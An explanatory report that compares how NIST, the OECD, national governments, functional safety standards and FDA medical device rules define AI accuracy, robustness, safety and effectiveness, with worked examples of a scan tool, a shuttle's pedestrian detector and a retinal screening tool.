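"SI" stands for super intelligence, the term President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence in September 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies still write "AI". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to *AI by any other name* (Dickey). The new title therefore does not mean that NIST has narrowed its subject to superhuman systems.

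NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the general framework to a technology or sector. One from July 2024 covers generative AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a profile on critical infrastructure. Profiles narrow the contexts an organisation must consider, but a power company and a water company would still have to choose their own thresholds.

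### From aims to a tailored evaluation

The framework calls for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), but an organisation still needs a way to design the tests. In August 2026, NIST proposed a four-stage method in draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). An organisation starts from its own testing objectives and develops a customised assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon.

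The assessment consists of several Events, like the decathlon its name suggests. Events and Tools together produce data on what NIST calls Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The assessment is intended for systems ranging from statistical models to language models and agents, and the draft includes a worked example and practical guidance.

A hospital could apply the idea to the scan tool with the objective of treating urgent patients sooner without missing more of them. One event might replay last month's scans from both types of scanner to provide evidence about accuracy and robustness. Another might have radiologists work a normal shift with the tool switched on, to show whether staff act on the alarms. Software that records when a radiologist opens each scan could serve as one of the assessment tools. This approach is close to NIST's stated purpose of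 assessing "real-world impact and outcomes", which a sensitivity figure alone cannot measure.

The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". But two hospitals that tailor their own assessments may be unable to compare results, and comparison was the main attraction of the ISO/IEC approach. A vendor with fifty customers could also face fifty different assessments. Hospitals could keep some comparability by agreeing to share a few events and reporting those results separately.

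The vocabulary of testing is still unsettled. NIST requested comments by 6 October 2026, and the first item it listed was the definition and use of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

NIST is also preparing a "zero draft" on the same subject, a preliminary text that it plans to submit to a standards body as a proposal for a voluntary standard. The draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026. Its planned scope includes requirements and objectives that organisations define for themselves and excludes specific test methods. If a standards body adopts it with that scope, organisations will have a standard way to plan an evaluation, but the standard won't set a threshold for passing it.

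### The OECD principle and national guidance

Many governments start from the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD adopted them in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, an AI system should function appropriately throughout its lifecycle and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks under normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

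The principle does not require performance to stay the same under all these conditions. A scan tool that refuses a damaged file, for example, may be functioning appropriately. Governments have the harder task of defining "appropriately" and "unreasonable", and they have defined them differently.

The UK's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, combines safety, security and robustness in one principle and leaves existing regulators to interpret it in their own sectors. Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with accompanying software, makes them separate principles. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2024) put reliability and robustness under safety. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers the subject through a list of risks. The table paraphrases these texts, using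 the 2024 edition for China.

| Text | Terms it defines or explains | Terms it merges | Terms it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principle | None separately; it describes one joint outcome for robust, secure and safe systems | Robustness, security and safety | Accuracy and reliability, which the principle does not mention |
| UK white paper | None separately; systems should function reliably and as intended | Safety, security and robustness | Accuracy, reliability and robustness, which regulators interpret |
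| Singapore, AI Verify | Safety as avoiding harm to people; robustness as functioning despite unexpected input | Reliability with repeatability and reproducibility | Accuracy, which is not one of its principles |
| Japan, business guidelines | Reliability as meeting requirements, including accurate output; robustness as keeping up performance and avoiding gross errors in varied conditions | Reliability and robustness, as parts of safety | Accuracy as a separate term |
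| China, governance framework | Weak robustness as susceptibility to changing conditions or malicious interference; unreliable output as untrue or unreasonable content | Safety and security, which share one Chinese word, *anquan* | Accuracy |

Definitions of reliability vary most between countries. A chatbot that gives the same wrong dose of a medicine every time someone asks meets part of Singapore's description, because its output is repeatable. It fails Japan's, because the output is not accurate enough for the purpose, and China's framework treats such output as unreliable. A company that calls its chatbot "reliable" in all three countries could be making three different claims.

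The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a requirement translated as "safety" may concern accidents, hacking or harmful content, and readers need the surrounding text to tell which. The UK approach is intended to let each regulator define robustness for its own sector, so a company selling one model to hospitals and banks may have to show that it is robust in two different senses.

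These texts are nonbinding guidance, but some of the same words appear in binding rules. For example, China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content.

### What the EU and the United States agreed on

European and American officials tried to narrow such differences with a shared glossary. The first edition had 65 terms. The second, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, added 13 and amended 24 after a public call for comments drew 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the original terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. With so few contributions, it could equally mean that few people had looked at those terms closely.

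Accuracy was the only main term for correct operation that the experts revised in the second edition. They define it as the closeness of computations or estimates to "the exact or true values". TS 5723, which NIST quotes, also allows for values that people accept as true. This difference matters for the scan tool because its developers can compare its results only with radiologists' labels, some of which are wrong. Under a strict reading of the transatlantic definition, agreement with those labels is only an estimate of accuracy.

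The glossary's entry for trustworthy AI combines the two sides' definitions. It first lists the EU expert group's three components, which are that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and then reproduces NIST's seven characteristics in full. Robustness is a separate component in the European list, but NIST places it under "valid and reliable". The European version is also broader, since it calls for robustness "from a technical and social perspective" to protect against unintentional harm.

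The experts reached agreement by placing two lists side by side in the entry, without deciding how they fit together. The entry is still useful because a company can see from it that neither side considers accuracy sufficient for trustworthy AI and that both care about unintended harm. But the company cannot use it to tell whether a robustness test that satisfies an American customer will satisfy a European one.

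The method also favoured terms that were already settled. The experts gave special attention to proposals with authoritative references and set aside comments on "pending" terms, which had no fixed definition in laws or institutional documents. This process can record existing agreement but is unlikely to produce it where the underlying texts conflict.

### Whether anyone can check a judgement

If every threshold depends on context, an outsider may be unable to show that an organisation has failed to comply. One hospital might require the scan tool to catch 85% of urgent scans and another 70%, each with a written reason. Both can truthfully report that they used human judgement, as NIST recommends. The framework also makes all the organisations involved jointly responsible for deciding whether AI suits a purpose, so a vendor and a hospital could each claim to have relied on the other.

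NIST describes its framework as voluntary, "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", and intends it to prompt organisations to think more critically about context. The framework divides this work into four functions. *Govern* covers responsibilities and procedures across the organisation, *map* establishes the context and its risks, *measure* assesses those risks, and *manage* covers decisions about how to respond. A hospital that works through all four will have a record of who accepted 70%, for which use and on what evidence. The record does not prove that 70% was a good choice, but critics can use it to challenge specific parts of the decision.

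Some of the guidance is also easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether an accuracy figure comes with a description of the test set and method. Singapore's AI Verify goes further and combines technical tests with checks of an organisation's processes. It reports the results without setting a pass mark.

A regulator can supply the authority that voluntary guidance lacks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises US national banks, and its framework, OCC (2026), guides examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in areas such as lending and fraud detection. The framework's components include a defined purpose and permitted use, risk classification, testing, documentation and independent challenge. An examiner can notice that a bank is using a lending model for a purpose the bank never approved, or that nobody tested the model for that purpose, without knowing the right error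 rate for every lending model.

The defence that the guidance is voluntary becomes weaker if courts and regulators start to rely on it. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring suggests that a different NIST document, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. If the same happened to the risk management framework, a judge might have to decide whether the hospital's 70% threshold was "appropriately justifiable". The framework would help the judge reconstruct how the hospital chose the threshold, but a medical expert would have to explain whether 70% was good enough.

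## Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk in functional safety standards

A functional safety engineer would start with a patient who dies of an untreated collapsed lung, rather than with whether the scan tool should catch 70% or 85% of urgent scans. The engineer would then work backwards through everything that has to happen first: the tool misses the scan, the scan waits in the queue until the next day, and nobody on the ward notices that the patient is struggling to breathe. Breaking any link in this chain could prevent the death, even if the tool's sensitivity stays the same.

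On this view, safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, and engineers establish it by reasoning backwards from harm. An accuracy score cannot establish safety, because it weights every error equally and leaves out what happens after the error. A more accurate tool can even be more dangerous if staff come to trust it and stop checking the scans it does not flag. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems, describes better accuracy as a sign of quality but "not generally enough" to ensure functional safety.

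### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

Standards committees take their basic safety vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Tolerable risk* is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", and *safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The first edition defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and the current one treats acceptable and tolerable risk as synonyms.

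The probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. For a driverless forklift, that means how often workers walk in its aisle, how often it fails to stop, and whether they have room to jump aside. Better software changes only how often it fails to stop. A wall between the forklift and the workers could remove nearly all the risk without changing the software.

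Guide 51 accordingly tells designers to first remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users, who may not follow it. Designers also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted. If a vendor can predict that busy hospitals will let unflagged scans wait for days, it should look for a design change or a safeguard before relying on a warning in the manual.

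Someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Guide 51 mentions society's values, cost and what is achievable, and it calls for a review of the tolerable level when better technology becomes affordable. TR 5469 bases tolerable risk on the "current state of the art" instead of on society's values. These two bases can lead to different limits. If every manufacturer's pedestrian detector misses people in wheelchairs, a new detector that also misses them matches the state of the art, but the public might well refuse to accept it.

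The level of acceptable risk can also shift in AI's favour. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone defending AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. He adds that he might some day have to explain why he left AI out when it would have prevented an accident.

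### Safety functions and integrity levels

Engineers apply these ideas using IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, including computers. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Engineers first analyse the hazards, then specify a *safety function* for each hazardous event and work out how dependable it must be. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there.

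Suppose a chemical vessel would burst once every ten years without protection, and the tolerable frequency is once in 5,000 years. An automatic cut-off that closes the inlet can then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. If the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten, independently of the cut-off, the cut-off can fail up to once in every 50 times.

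IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It expresses them as a probability of failure per demand for functions that act no more than about once a year, and as an hourly failure rate for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
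| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The same cut-off needs SIL 2 when used alone but only SIL 1 alongside the relief valve, so a component has no safety level of its own. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, notes that engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that this does not give the part a final SIL. A vendor's claim to sell a "SIL 2 neural network" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the rest of the safety function.

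One dangerous failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous operation, so nobody can demonstrate SIL 4 just by watching a device work. The draft treats that failure rate as the lowest that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers had been told that the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had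 only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air, even though the computer had performed as specified throughout.

In the opposite case, the cut-off on the pressure vessel shuts the plant down twice a week for no reason. It is very unreliable, but each false shutdown leaves the vessel in a safe state, and SIL targets cover only dangerous failures. The vessel may not stay safe, though, because workers who are fed up with the shutdowns may disconnect the cut-off. Guide 51 acknowledges that even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated".

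### Why learned components fit badly

Some failures are random. For example, a relay wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate from other relays. A *systematic* failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and recurs under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. Software failures are systematic, and according to the IEC draft their probability "cannot in general be quantified". The standard therefore prescribes development methods drawn from industrial experience. A developer who meets all the requirements may claim the target failure rate for the function, so a SIL 2 claim that depends on software is largely a claim about how people developed the software.

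Many of those methods assume that an engineer can trace a specification through the design into the code. TR 5469 notes that a learned model has only its training data in place of a specification. A reviewer therefore cannot find the line of code that makes a vehicle stop for a child and check it against the requirement.

Fixing one problem in a neural network can also cause another. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually give each hazard its own countermeasure and test it separately. But if they add pictures of children at dusk to a detector's training data, the retrained network may recognise those children and get worse at recognising cyclists in bright sun. Every such change puts earlier test results in doubt. Methods that choose tests according to the program's structure also help less, because a network's structure does not correspond to the structure of the problem.

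For a long time, functional safety standards offered little help with AI. While experts were still drafting TR 5469, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation (KAN) reported in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that it had found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508. TR 5469 reports that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it.

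### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI by how well engineers can assure its safety and by what it does in the system. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand could qualify. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, nobody knows of adequate methods. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

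The usage levels describe the AI's role. The examples here concern a driverless shuttle.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that helps write the braking software |
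| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | A tool that helps write the lens-check software |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids crowds, so the shuttle brakes less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | A system that chooses music for passengers |

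The scheme allows AI to keep learning during operation only at level D, so the music player can continue adapting to its passengers. At every other level, including that of the braking network, training must finish before the system goes into use.

The scheme is useful for deciding where to focus effort, but the line between Class II and Class III is partly circular. A network belongs in Class II if additional methods can reduce the risk far enough, which is what its developer is trying to prove. The developer has an interest in concluding that the methods are sufficient, and a technical report contains no requirements that would prevent this.

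A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should supply requirements. According to BSI, experts in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. The BSI proposal says it is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, Part 2 will give guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. None of the three appears to be finished. Part 2 is still in development, and the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

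The delay matters because IEC 61508 is about to depend on this work. The 2025 draft of its third edition covers Class I software, but covers Class II software only together with the additional requirements in TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, though engineers can still apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If the final text keeps the 2025 wording and TS 22440 comes out later, the standard will for a time refer developers of Class II systems to unpublished requirements.

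### Harm without any fault

Leveson's reactor computer did what its specification required, and so does a pedestrian detector that runs perfectly but fails to recognise a man carrying a mattress. Nothing has broken and the code contains no bug in the ordinary sense, but the network isn't good enough at recognising people for the job.

ISO 26262, the automotive version of functional safety, deals with malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns the risk that remains when everything works as designed but the design falls short, or when a driver misuses the system in a predictable way. It applies where a vehicle's safety depends on sensors and software correctly interpreting the surroundings.

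ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO (2024) acknowledges in its introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for the document to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Manufacturers instead have to argue, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low for each project.

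That is a fair response to the problem, but whoever judges the argument must then do much of the work. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so the team training a network receives its safety requirements from them. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

### A pedestrian detector from hazard to fallback

A driverless shuttle carries visitors around a hospital campus at 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres an hour. A camera takes ten pictures a second, and a neural network looks for people in them. The figures in this example are invented.

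The engineers start with the harm of the shuttle hitting someone. The hazardous event is the shuttle failing to brake for a person in its path. They also record the opposite event, in which the shuttle brakes hard for a shadow and a standing passenger falls. Making the network more sensitive reduces the first risk but increases the second, so they have to assess both together.

Following Guide 51's order, they look for design changes before they change the network. A fence would keep people off part of the route. Halving the speed would cut the braking distance by three quarters. Near parked cars, slowing down may be the only remedy, because a child can step out too close for the shuttle to stop, even if it detects the child immediately.

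The *safety requirement* for the open stretches is that the vehicle must stop at least 2 metres short of anyone in its path. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, braking takes 8 metres. The vehicle travels another 4 metres in the half second before the brakes respond. The command to brake must therefore come when the person is at least 14 metres away.

From this they derive the *requirement on the model*. They allow half a second for detection, in which the camera takes five pictures and the shuttle travels 4 metres. The network must recognise the person in at least one of the five pictures taken between 18 and 14 metres.

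Suppose tests show that the network misses a person in 10% of pictures. If the misses were independent, it would miss the person in all five pictures in one encounter in 100,000. But perhaps it never recognises people under large umbrellas, who make up one pedestrian in a hundred. The average miss rate per picture can still be 10%, yet the network now misses the person in all five pictures in at least one encounter in a hundred. If people cross in front of the shuttle 200 times a year, it fails to brake for someone about twice a year instead of once in 500 years.

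TR 5469 connects the test data to the hazard analysis to find such gaps. Testers check whether the data include enough varied examples of every dangerous scenario the analysis identified and of all its reasonable variations. They also check whether results stay stable under changes that a person would consider irrelevant. For the shuttle, this means testing with pictures of people with umbrellas, in wheelchairs and lying on the ground, in rain and at dusk, and with umbrellas of different colours.

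The network will still miss somebody, so the engineers add a *fallback outside the model*. A laser scanner with a fixed rule stops the shuttle for any solid object ahead, whether or not the network recognises it. If the scanner misses one person in 1,000, independently of the camera, the two failures a year fall to one every 500 years. TR 5469 favours this kind of architecture, which can tolerate a failure, over improving the AI alone.

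The calculation assumes that the two protections fail independently. Heavy rain could blind the camera and the scanner at the same moment, and then having both is little better than having one. The fixed rule also makes the shuttle brake for every pigeon and cardboard box. TR 5469 notes that a simple limit can be so restrictive that the system ends up behaving like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using a network. Adding a human attendant does not easily solve these problems either. In the report's example, a driver takes over from an automated car without realising that it was driving slowly because of ice.

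With 500 shuttles in service, a failure rate of one per shuttle every 500 years means an average of one failure a year across the fleet. Some pedestrians will get out of the way. This calculation helps show how large the remaining risk is, but the operator, the regulator and the people who walk across the campus have to decide whether it is tolerable.

The answer also stops being valid if the setting changes. If the operator raises the speed to 10 metres per second, the network has to start recognising people at 24.5 metres instead of 18. The old test results then no longer support the safety requirement, even though the network is no worse and pedestrians look the same. TR 5469 gives a similar case, a machine that runs faster than its model allows for, as an example of concept drift.

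### Harm that is not an injury

Hazard analysis works best for physical accidents, such as crushed hands and burst pressure vessels. Guide 51 counts injury, ill health and damage to property or the environment as harm. Suppose a city uses a model to refuse housing benefit claims that look fraudulent, and it wrongly refuses immigrants twice as often as other applicants. A wrongful refusal might lead to some of these harms, but Guide 51 does not count the discrimination itself as harm.

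A committee could add violations of rights to the definition, but other parts of the method would still fit badly. A wrongful refusal is harder to notice than a burst vessel because it looks like any other refusal, and the pattern shows up only in statistics that somebody has to collect. The shuttle has a safe state, which is to stand still, but a benefits office does not, because families still owe rent if it stops paying. Setting a tolerable frequency, as engineers would set a pressure limit, is also a strange way to treat discrimination.

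Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that reasoning backwards from harm works here too. The analyst starts with a family that loses its home after a wrongful refusal and looks for ways to prevent the events that led to it. The city could let the model approve claims but not refuse them, and send every doubtful case to an official with a deadline. Then no family would lose its home on the model's decision alone, even if the model were badly biased. This is safer design in Guide 51's sense, and an engineer who looked only at the model's error rate might not think of it.

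Unequal treatment also matters in physical safety, and Guide 51 partly addresses it. The guide calls for assessing the risk to each affected group of users, with attention to people at greater risk because of age or disability. If the shuttle's detector works for everyone except wheelchair users, the average risk may look tolerable even though wheelchair users bear most of it.

The reply is convincing about the method but much less so about the threshold for acceptable risk. Under the redesigned system, immigrants' claims might still go to the slow queue twice as often. An analyst can find and measure that difference and suggest ways to reduce it, but cannot determine from "the current values of society" how much of it to tolerate. Engineers setting a limit for pressure vessels can draw on long experience of accidents and regulation, but for discrimination they have to turn to equality law,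 which may prohibit the difference no matter how rarely it causes further harm.

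## Effectiveness as demonstrated benefit in medical device regulation

Functional safety engineers work backwards from possible injuries. Medical device regulators are also concerned about injuries, but they want evidence that a device benefits patients too. They consider an AI system effective only if using it produces the intended result in the people it is meant for.

Measures that seem close to a benefit have misled doctors before. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular beats were more likely to die. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported a trial in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

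AI tools can have a similar gap between output and benefit. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a tool reads photographs of the retina in a family doctor's clinic and refers patients to an eye specialist. Of 1,000 patients with diabetes, 100 need treatment. The tool flags 90 of them, but only half of those go to the specialist, so 45 get treated. Raising the tool's sensitivity to 95% would get two or three more patients treated, while phoning flagged patients to raise attendance to 80% would get 27 more treated. If 45 patients would have reached a specialist without the tool, it has not changed the number treated, however accurate it is.

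### The two legal tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR Part 860*) sets out a test for each, and was still in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Medical Device Classification Procedures*, 2026).

A device is *safe* if valid scientific evidence shows that the probable health benefits of its intended use "outweigh any probable risks", given adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show that the device poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

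A device is *effective* if such evidence shows that its intended use, with adequate directions and warnings, will give "clinically significant results" in "a significant portion of the target population".

Unlike the Guide 51 definition of safety, the first test includes benefit. A heart pump that sometimes causes strokes can pass if its users would otherwise die. A retinal tool fails if it helps nobody and carries any risk, such as falsely reassuring a patient who then skips an eye examination.

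The second test is about what happens when people use the device, so accuracy alone does not show that a device meets it. The regulation gives no number for "a significant portion" and does not specify whether a clinically significant result for a diagnostic tool is a correct diagnosis or an improvement in the patient's health. The FDA's guidance on pivotal studies covers both diagnostic outcome studies, which follow what happens to patients, and diagnostic performance studies, which compare a tool's output with a reference standard.

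A real retinal tool, IDx-DR, took the second route. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics and compared the tool's results with those of an expert reading centre. The tool had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, and the FDA authorised it in 2018. The trial was a serious test in real clinics, but it did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

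The regulation accepts evidence ranging from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories by qualified experts, but not isolated case reports or unsubstantiated opinions. Evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations, which compare the device with no treatment, a placebo, an existing treatment or the documented experience of earlier patients. The FDA can accept other valid evidence if it is sufficient.

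### Substantial equivalence

Few developers of AI medical devices have to prove effectiveness directly. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and reporting. Class II devices also need special controls, which can include performance testing and surveillance after sale. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must prove safety and effectiveness directly.

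Most AI devices are in Class II, and their manufacturers usually file a 510(k) notification to show that a new device is *substantially equivalent* to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. Under the U.S. Code, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), an equivalent device takes the predicate's class and requirements, and one that is not equivalent goes into Class III.

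A developer with no predicate can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put a new kind of device into Class I or II. The FDA authorised IDx-DR this way, and later retinal tools could use it as a predicate.

Relying on equivalence to an earlier device is sensible. If one tool helps patients by finding damaged retinas, a second tool that finds them equally well in the same patients should help too, and repeating the whole study would delay it for little gain. But small losses can add up, because each device is compared with its predicate rather than a fixed standard. If reviewers accepted a sensitivity two percentage points below the predicate's each time, the fifth successor to a tool with 90% sensitivity could be down to 80% without any single drop looking alarming. Gaps in the evidence also carry over. If nobody measured patient outcomes for the first tool, showing that a second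 tool is equivalent doesn't establish that it improves those outcomes.

Special controls can limit this kind of decline because they apply to every device of a type. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists new regulations for two types of software, one of which analyses pictures from a swallowed camera. The special controls for that type address algorithm failure and false positives, among other risks. The FDA first applied this classification in December 2023 and took almost three years to publish the rule.

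### The three parts of a clinical evaluation

*Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, organises the evidence in more detail. It divides clinical evaluation into three parts, shown here for the retinal tool.

| Part | General question | Question for the retinal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Is the output linked to the medical condition? | Do these changes in a photograph indicate damage from diabetes? |
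| Analytical validation | Does the software process its inputs correctly and produce accurate, reliable and precise output? | Does it flag the right photographs, and give the same photograph the same result twice? |
| Clinical validation | Does using the output achieve the intended purpose in the target population, in clinical care? | Do the right patients reach a specialist and benefit? |

An accuracy figure from a test set is evidence for the second part. It cannot establish the first, because a model can learn to reproduce labels that have no medical meaning. For example, a tool might agree with its labellers 95% of the time about which retinas look "stressed", even if that look is unrelated to any disease. It also cannot establish the third, because a test set does not capture events in patient care, such as missed appointments. The chest-scan tool's 94.95% accuracy is likewise evidence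 only for the second part.

In practice, the second and third parts, analytical and clinical validation, can overlap. *SaMD Clinical Evaluation* (Chen, 2026), an industry guide, lists sensitivity and specificity under analytical validation. But it also says that retrospective studies calculating the same measures can provide clinical validation, if the data represent the intended patients and have a reliable reference standard. IMDRF's definition allows this because, although "clinically meaningful" means a positive impact on health, the outcome can be one related to the software's function, such as a diagnosis. A vendor can therefore call its tool "clinically validated" whether it has measured how often diagnoses are correct or how often patients keep their sight.

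IMDRF expects more rigorous evidence for riskier software. Software that informs the management of a non-serious condition falls in its lowest risk category, and software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition falls in the highest. All software with a medical purpose needs some clinical validation, but a manufacturer may use existing studies, including studies of a different intended use if it can justify the extrapolation.

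European Commission guidance on medical software uses the same three parts. IMDRF's (2026) draft on laboratory tests has close equivalents, called scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. The FDA, by contrast, withdrew its guidance adopting the 2017 document in January 2026. *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (McCarty, 2026) links the withdrawal to a recent relaxation of digital health regulation. The legal tests did not change. Chen argues that manufacturers now have to meet the same standard without a prescribed route, which gives them more freedom but makes it harder to predict what a reviewer will accept.

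### Planned changes to an authorised device

Developers of AI tools often want to retrain them after authorisation, but a significant change to a device ordinarily requires a new submission. A *predetermined change control plan* describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how it will assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

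The retinal tool's developer might plan to support a new camera model. The plan could require at least 1,000 new photographs for retraining and a test set never used for training. It could also allow release only if sensitivity reaches 85% on the new camera and stays above 87% on the old one. The developer can immediately release an update that meets these conditions. A version that also detects glaucoma would fall outside the plan because it has a new intended use.

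The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance for AI devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the cases that still need a new submission. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

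A plan like this controls accuracy better than benefit. Every update to the retinal tool has to pass a test on photographs, but nobody repeats the study of what clinics do with the results. That is reasonable when an update adds support for a new camera, but less so when it doubles the number of referrals, because specialists may run out of appointments. A careful plan would also limit the referral rate.

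### The state of FDA guidance

The change control guidance is one of the few final FDA guidance documents written specifically for AI devices. The table shows the status of the main documents in late 2026.

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Predetermined change control plans | Final guidance, August 2025 |
| Lifecycle management and marketing submissions for AI devices | Draft, January 2025 |
| Clinical evaluation of medical software | Withdrawn, January 2026 |
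| Clinical decision support software | Revised final guidance, January 2026 |
| Generative AI devices | Discussion paper, August 2026; draft guidance planned |

The lifecycle draft is the broadest of these. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as covering the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI devices, and what a manufacturer should submit. The FDA had it on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027.

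The FDA does not ask these questions of all software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a program that recommends one approved drug for a doctor to consider. The FDA will not enforce device requirements against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The agency still reviews software in general, and in April 2026 it rejected a petition to exempt certain products from part of the 510(k) process (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026).

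### What authorised devices had shown

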